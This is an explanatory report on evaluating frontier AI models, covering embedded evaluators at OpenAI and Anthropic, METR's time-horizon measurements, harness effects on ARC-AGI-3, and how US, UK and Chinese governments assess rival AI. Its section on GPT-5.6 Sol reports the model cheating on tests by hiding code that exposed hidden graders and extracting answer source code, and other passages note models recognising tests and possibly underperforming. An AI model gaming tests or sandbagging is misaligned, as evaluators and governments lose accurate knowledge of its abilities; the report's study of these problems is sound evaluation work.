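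Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator. The choice was awkward because the two already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both). On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

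OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

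These terms prevent OpenAI from hiding a bad result, but readers may still have to accept some of Apollo's conclusions without seeing why it reached them. Senators were in a similar position in 1960, when Allen Dulles could not tell them how he knew about failed Soviet missile tests.

Assessors also have limited access to OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,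 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

A dispute in October makes the restriction on employees more troubling. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC article, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which matters whichever side is right, because evaluators need employees to tell them where to look.

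By December, both companies had let evaluators in or signed agreements to do so, though OpenAI's agreements were narrower than its promise. OpenAI's first assessments concern how its models behave during training and internal use, and whether its safeguards work. They may reveal much about misbehaviour but leave outsiders unsure how capable the models are. To judge capabilities, governments still rely heavily on voluntary testing agreements, such as those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under one, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent in 2025 but tested its defences against attack only after release.

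## What tests of a frontier model can miss

Evaluators can have full access to a model and still be unsure what it can do. In June 2026 OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and read the model's raw written reasoning. From a single set of test runs, METR (2026) calculated that Sol could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

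### Why a score is usually a minimum

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, time and computing power to get a model to show its full ability in a test. A model that solves a problem without cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails may have failed only because a tool was broken or it had too little time. A test score is therefore usually a lower bound on ability.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff test a new model. They first try it on a few practice tasks, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check that it had enough room to finish. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

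Mistakes in setting up a test can have a large effect on a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose players must work out the rules and goal for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves too. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much.

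### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found a similar effect itself. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table shows four of the six levels.

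| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do. The choice between them affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to none, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the run cost less.

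Both scores are valid, but they suit different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions. Someone assessing what a rival can do should give more weight to the higher score, because the rival will use the best set-up it has.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that it did so too. On the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

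### How a score can be too high

Leaked questions can raise a model's test score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, and a random fifth of the test's questions have leaked. If it gets all the leaked questions right and 60% of the rest, it scores 68%. CAISI guards against leaks by keeping some of its tests private. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 specialists helped to draw up, recommends keeping tests secure so that developers cannot game them.

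Developers can also raise a score without seeing any questions, by training heavily on the same kinds of task. The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's chart was vulnerable to this because only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would have raised a model's result noticeably, and most of the tasks were hacking puzzles or machine-learning problems, which companies were training their models to do anyway. A model trained this way has real skills, but they may be narrower than its score suggests.

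A model can also cheat during the test. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes successfully half the time. The model is usually several times faster than a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

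To calculate a horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. CAISI's scale uses a curve of the same shape, but CAISI infers each task's difficulty from models' results rather than human times. A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much higher or lower chance than 50% on a particular two-hour task. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

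METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol's early submissions contained concealed code, which revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its measured horizon is therefore below 20 hours in the first case, exactly 20 hours in the second and above 20 hours in the third.

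| How METR counted Sol's cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks without cheating, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Discarding the suspect attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that estimate's confidence interval runs to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure counts finding an answer key as if Sol had written the program. METR also considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

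The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. METR (2026) had estimated in January that horizons were doubling every 131 days, so the choice of counting rule changed the estimate by about 20 months of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. The highest would have put it far ahead of both.

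METR concluded that Sol was probably not much better than the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A government assessing a foreign company's model would have the trend but probably not the scores.

### Easy tests, old results and models that recognise a test

Once a model solves everything in a test, the test can no longer show how much better it is than the previous model. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The test therefore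 distinguishes the two Astra models only by time and cost. The institute described its results as a minimum and thought the models could probably do more.

Results can also be out of date when they appear. A randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology came out in February 2026, but its participants had used models from mid-2025. The delay was hard to avoid, because a good trial with human participants takes months to run and analyse. But readers could mistake the results for evidence about the best models available in February 2026.

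Some models can also tell that they are being tested and may then behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. This is a bigger problem for tests of whether a model will misbehave than for tests of skill, because a model cannot solve a hard problem just by knowing that it is in a test. But a model could still do worse than it is able to, and a skill test would then understate its ability.

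### Forecasts of test scores

People who build these tests have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. The British institute made this mistake with Zero Energy. ARC Prize expected AI models to need more moves than people to solve its games, but in the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

Another group of researchers measures the longest tasks that models can do without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the model neared the limit of what the test can measure.

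A METR researcher had a similar experience with ordinary time horizons, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative" just a month after she made them. When she made them, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend up to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the new figures are not strictly comparable with the old ones.

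These cases do not show how often forecasts are too low, because people are more likely to write about a forecast that embarrassed them than about one that came true. Other forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, projected that by late 2026 models would be completing software tasks that take people months.

The trend in horizons is more reliable than any one model's horizon. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. If horizons double every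 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the estimated date at which models reach a given level by a little over four months, about as long as some published estimates of the Chinese lag.

### Scores and practical work

Models are less useful at work than their test scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

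The writer Ramez Naam claims the largest gap between benchmark results and performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own employees' use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores, at the same success rate, are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

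Part of this gap comes from the way METR measures time. The people METR pays are new to each project, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times as fast. If so, the unexplained gap is only three- or fourfold. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure upwards, because researchers sometimes give a model vague or impossible tasks. More importantly, he claims that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. A constant gap would only delay practical gains, but a widening one would mean that benchmarks are a poor guide to them. However, five months of data from one company is weak evidence of a lasting difference.

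How much this matters depends on the use. An employer needs work that is right nearly every time, but an attacker can keep trying. A model with a 20% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Unreliability at office work is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, and several models have already broken into real organisations.

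METR had much deeper access in a later study of Anthropic, but its estimates were still imprecise. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it examined the company's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that figure. Two economists whom Naam cites, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can do little to settle this, because before the report came out Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

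## How governments assess rival AI and who hears the result

Tests of frontier models give uncertain results, which officials must turn into advice for a leader with little time to read. In the United States, one group of officials tests Chinese models and another briefs the president about China. On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, who already ran the intelligence agencies, to coordinate AI policy. Secret intelligence on Chinese AI now has a short route to the president, but it is less clear how the test results will reach him.

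### Who does the assessing

CAISI, in the Commerce Department, can test an open-weight Chinese model without anyone's permission, but it needs a developer's agreement to test an American model before release. It publishes much of what it finds. But it can learn little from testing a released model about what the developer is training next.

Intelligence agencies might learn that from an intercepted message or a talkative employee. In June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, Trump told the director of national intelligence, who oversees the agencies, to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI, from chips to applications, and on foreign AI policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department is to plan how to share the findings with allies.

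This order is in one of six paragraphs on national security capabilities. Four of the six have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but this one has none. Most of the memorandum is about getting American AI to soldiers and analysts faster, though some of it could also improve assessment. Trump ordered work on standard methods for testing AI, a reserve of outside experts, and partnerships in which agencies and willing companies might share intelligence about threats.

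Trump's memorandum does not mention CAISI, and the commerce secretary is not among its 15 addressees. A classified annex, which Trump promised within 90 days, may give the Commerce Department a role. Otherwise the evidence needed to forecast a Chinese company's next model is likely to stay fragmented. An intelligence officer may know how many chips the company has bought, while a CAISI tester knows what its last model could do.

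Britain divides the work similarly. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, tests models. The Joint Intelligence Committee, in the Cabinet Office, gives ministers the intelligence agencies' agreed judgments, and the Ministry of Defence has its own intelligence staff.

### What China can see

China has strong reasons to assess American AI, but outsiders mostly have to infer how it does so. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it is "safe to assume" China monitors both American government laboratories and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. His guess about collection is reasonable, but it leaves open what Chinese analysts conclude.

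Arnold thinks Chinese spies have an easier task than American ones. He describes security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax", and points out that China's government can watch its citizens with few restrictions. Leading Chinese companies also have close ties to the state. American analysts' one advantage is that they can examine the open-weight models those companies publish.

If Arnold is right, the two governments will tend to make different mistakes. American analysts can test a released Chinese model thoroughly and still fail to anticipate its successor. Chinese analysts may know more about unreleased American models, but they could mistake a lab's ambitious internal plans for progress.

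### Fifty words on China

Congress requires the intelligence agencies to report annually on worldwide threats. In the AI section of the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) assessed China in two sentences totaling about 50 words. The agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it aims to replace the United States as global leader by 2030. They added that China is spreading the use of AI at home and abroad, helped by its skilled workers, large datasets, government money and foreign partnerships.

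Neither sentence names a model, estimates a capability lag, identifies a source or gives a level of confidence. The agencies did publish numbers on other subjects in the same document. They estimated al-Qaeda's membership at 15,000 to 28,000 and predicted that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035.

"Most capable competitor" is a ranking, so it would be true whether China were one month or five years behind. The 2030 date is an aim, so it is evidence of intention rather than capability.

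The agencies were listing China's strengths in adopting AI, where a large workforce and state money may well help, but a hurried reader could take the list as a claim about the models themselves. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, disputes that workers and data give China much of an advantage in frontier models. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same, mostly Western, material.

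Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. In her prepared statement, Gabbard (2026) repeated the sentence about China's aim and added that the widespread use of AI would pose risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." "Does not" would make more sense, so this may be a typing error. A senator reading the statement could not have told whether the agencies thought China might overtake the United States.

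Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was much more prominent in the report than in the 2024 and 2025 editions, but noted that the agencies had dropped any meaningful discussion of disinformation and election interference. According to the article, Gabbard said China ran an August 2025 extortion campaign. Her prepared text attributes it only to "cyber actors" who used an AI tool. She may have named China aloud, or the article may have made her claim firmer than it was.

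The agencies offered policymakers more information in a classified setting, so the public version is weak evidence of how much they know. Secret collection could help most in assessing models that China has not released. Companies and most voters still get little information from the agencies. Matthew Wein, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, told The Cipher Brief (2026) that a government strategy would help companies understand how officials assess China's capabilities.

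### Who advises the president

Clayton heads a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred term for AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is about 1 February 2027.

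Clayton is a lawyer who has chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and led federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice but has never worked in the technology industry. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Trump also takes advice on AI from David Sacks, who held the informal title of AI czar before Clayton, and from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

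As DNI, Clayton is already the president's principal intelligence adviser, so he can take the agencies' judgments about Chinese AI directly to Trump. CAISI's test results have no obvious route to the president, and none of the members Trump named comes from the Commerce Department, though he may add others. Clayton's staff can still read CAISI's public reports, and the commerce secretary can raise them with Trump. Among the named members, Michael's job is the closest to the technology, and Kupor's office is responsible for starting the reserve of outside experts.

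Even good access would not guarantee that Trump hears an accurate assessment. In 1967 White House advisers knew of the higher count of communist forces in Vietnam, but the formal estimate omitted it because of the trouble it would cause. Clayton also has a policy to defend. He said on television in September that no American should think pausing AI development was a good strategy, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." An analyst who concluded that China was years behind would weaken his case.

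Trump does hear other views. KUNR reports that Sacks has backed the idea of a slowdown and said AI companies can begin one without anyone's permission. Huang has a commercial interest in the government's view of Chinese AI, because it affects which chips Nvidia may sell in China. By the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic suppliers.

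### A standing technical team

In his April 2025 testimony on DeepSeek, Fist noted that Huawei had surprised Washington in the same way in 2023 by releasing a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip.

The standing team he wanted would have five tasks. It would use research papers, code and other indirect signs to predict what unreleased models could do. It would interpret the specifications of foreign chips, and combine what the intelligence agencies and American developers know. It would also forecast dangers, particularly in hacking and biology, and advise on policies that need technical detail, such as export control limits.

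CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models cover part of this work, but they came after the models were released. A warning has to come before release, so predicting unreleased models is the most valuable of Fist's five tasks, and probably the hardest.

Fist wanted to hire people who had worked on the largest models, many of whom are in their twenties. He noted that the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45, while the median age was 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on the Apollo moon programme. The comparison is less persuasive than it sounds, because those projects built things, and assessing a rival is a different skill. Former members of the Manhattan Project's intelligence section helped produce the estimate that was wrong by nearly four years about the date of the first Soviet bomb. Experience training large models matters more than youth, and even experienced people need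 somebody to challenge their assumptions.

He suggested housing the team at NIST because it has flexible hiring rules, fairly high pay and technical credibility. National security is not NIST's main job, so the commerce secretary or the National Security Council would have to assign it the work.

A team at NIST could also come under political pressure. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, promotes American technology, and its secretary had called DeepSeek "far behind" based on mixed results. The Pentagon would be tempted to overstate a rival's abilities, since a stronger rival helps justify a larger budget. Publishing full scores and methods is probably a better safeguard than choosing the right department, because readers can then check whether a politician's summary matches the results.

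### Open sources and rival analysts

Agencies could also make better use of public information. Merchant (2023), in *Congress to the intel community*, describes a review by Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee of the early weeks of COVID-19. The reviewers found that the most useful early warnings had come from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, and they saw little sign that secret collection had helped policymakers.

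Officers who work on classified networks often cannot easily reach the ordinary internet. Some experts also suspect that agencies value information more highly because it is secret. Most of the 18 American intelligence agencies had a programme for open-source intelligence by 2023, but Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, admitted that they were not learning from one another. One programme, at the Department of Homeland Security, had ten people.

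Opponents of a new open-source agency feared that it would add bureaucracy and take money from existing ones. Fist's team faces the same objection, which has become stronger since he testified because Trump has given AI work to the DNI, the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the Energy Department. Frederick Kagan of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought the government should learn to use the analysis that outsiders already publish instead of trying to buy up the field. Doing so is cheap, but outsiders choose their own subjects and may not study the model an official is worried about.

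Carmen Medina, a former deputy director of intelligence at the CIA, suggested an experiment in which a small group of analysts using only open sources would compete for several years against colleagues with top-secret clearances. Her plan has an advantage over Team B because the two groups would use different evidence, and their records would show which had done better.

The contest would need many forecasts to show reliably which group is better. Suppose one group gets 75% of its yes-or-no forecasts right on average and the other 70%. After 100 forecasts each, the weaker group would tie or win by luck more than one time in five. After 640 each, that would happen only about one time in 40.

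Open sources also have limits. In their study of AI outside human control, Bollinger and colleagues concluded that public evidence can complement closed data but cannot replace it. This probably also applies to evidence about an unreleased foreign model.

Another proposal is for analysts to use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for weighing evidence. In one of them, an analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and gives most weight to evidence that fits some explanations and contradicts others. For example, Kimi K3 may have scored poorly on hacking because Moonshot was unable to train those skills, didn't try, or hid them from testers. The low scores fit all three explanations, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as a research paper by Moonshot's staff on hacking. The procedure works only if somebody thinks of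 the right explanation, and it takes time that officials may not have in a crisis.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Errors in assessment would be especially dangerous under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence proposed in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, and assume that a state with sole control of it could dominate the others. Rival states would therefore watch one another's projects and sabotage any that came close to building superintelligence, by hacking or even with missiles. The threat of sabotage would deter states from trying to race ahead.

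A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under this proposal, a state must act before its rival succeeds, so the arrangement depends on judging the rival's progress correctly. The proposal calls for governments to support the arrangement by communicating with each other, spying, preparing means of sabotage and building data centres far from cities.

Arnold objects that states could easily misjudge that progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was about to pull ahead, and attack, when China was only building a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new kind of model that needed few chips.

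He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are easier to watch than new algorithms, which may matter as much.
- Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow.
- Many laboratories at many sites are doing the work, including at least a dozen in the United States.
- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, partly because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal it.

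Arnold's main example for the first reason is DeepSeek R1, which fits poorly because most of its methods were already public. The other three reasons are stronger. He also expects states to understate their progress to avoid sabotage, so deception would lead rivals to underestimate them, the opposite of the effect of Khrushchev's boasts about missiles.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this. They called for ways to tell dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve consumers, and suggested that AI might one day help verify what rivals are doing. Arnold answers that the verification tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. He still considers the proposal a useful start and wants states to track more indicators and agree on clear thresholds for action.

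A fairly good monitoring system could still raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that spies detect 90% of such cases but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. In 1,000 years there would be 20 real cases, 18 of them detected, and 49 false alarms, so only 27% of the alarms would be real.

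Whether a 27% chance justifies sabotage depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If missing a real case is 20 times as bad as sabotaging a harmless project, a government should act whenever the probability is above about 5%. It would then commit sabotage after every alarm, and nearly three-quarters of its targets would be harmless.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on how much a lead in AI would change. James Fearon argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely try to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, because it could not test the attack and the rival could hide or disconnect its weapons. If he is right, ignoring a real alarm would be less disastrous. If that were only twice as bad as a mistaken attack, a government should act only when the chance that the alarm is real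 exceeds 33%, so a 27% chance would not be enough.

Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces may attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed itself as the danger because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Arnold's argument also counts against Kreps's suggestion, since faster progress gives assessors less time to notice a breakthrough.

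Inspection could reduce the uncertainty, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often identical, as civilian and military biology can be, so inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks. This would help an assessor identify a system's purpose, but not its capabilities.

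### How large a lead is enough

Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development also depends on assessments of China. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because Chinese projects that have not slowed would otherwise overtake them.

The table shows that if Chinese companies keep their current pace, American companies lose one month of their lead for every month they stop, or for every two months they work at half speed.

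| American slowdown | Lead used up | Starting from a 4-month lead | Starting from an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed for six months | 3 months | 1 month ahead | 5 months ahead |
| Half speed for a year | 6 months | 2 months behind | 2 months ahead |
| Complete stop for a year | 12 months | 8 months behind | 4 months behind |

Several estimates put China four to eight months behind the United States in AI in 2026. If China kept a constant pace, a year of American work at half speed would shorten the lead by six months, enough to erase a four-month lead but not an eight-month one. But if Chinese companies learn a lot from American models' answers, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

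Amodei concluded that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that no measured lead will satisfy them, because their worry is mainly psychological. When benchmarks show China behind, they point to its engineers, electricity and data, or to the popularity of its open-weight models. She thinks they mistake Chinese plans for achievements, resources for usable capabilities, and a few striking examples for the whole country.

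She answers several of these worries with figures. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. China's large supply of raw data is also less useful than it was. She cites an estimate that the early stage of training, which uses such data, will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

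Qian's evidence about attitudes in Washington comes largely from her own conversations, so it cannot show how common those attitudes are. Some of the worry is also reasonable, since an official who thinks the lead is eight months, give or take four, should plan for less than eight. But that official is still planning around a specific number, and a politician who opposes a slowdown because the lead is too small ought to be able to say what lead would be enough.

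Some officials treat the existing lead as sufficient for certain purposes. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the United States could have productive talks with China about AI "because we are in the lead". A lead of a few months may matter little militarily, because armed forces take years to put new models to use. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster.

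### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times. Someone playing the national security adviser led a discussion of uncertain claims about AI, and the participants recommended what the president should do.

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said its model had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

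Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically believable. The intelligence report was about a decision, and a government can decide to build something in a year without having the ability to do it. The American company was asking for help, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Fist had proposed something similar that April.

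Because the participants lacked that ability, their advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its programme or speed up the American one, while those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. The participants also disagreed about what AGI was, and so about how much time the president had.

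Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, which made sense even if the intelligence was wrong because they would probably do limited harm. Actions against China's programme carried more risk because they could destabilise relations between two nuclear powers.

In six runs of a role-playing exercise, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. That would save time, but it would also remove a stage at which another agency could challenge an uncertain report. The exercise suggests how such a report could lead to a hasty decision, though it cannot show what a real president would do.
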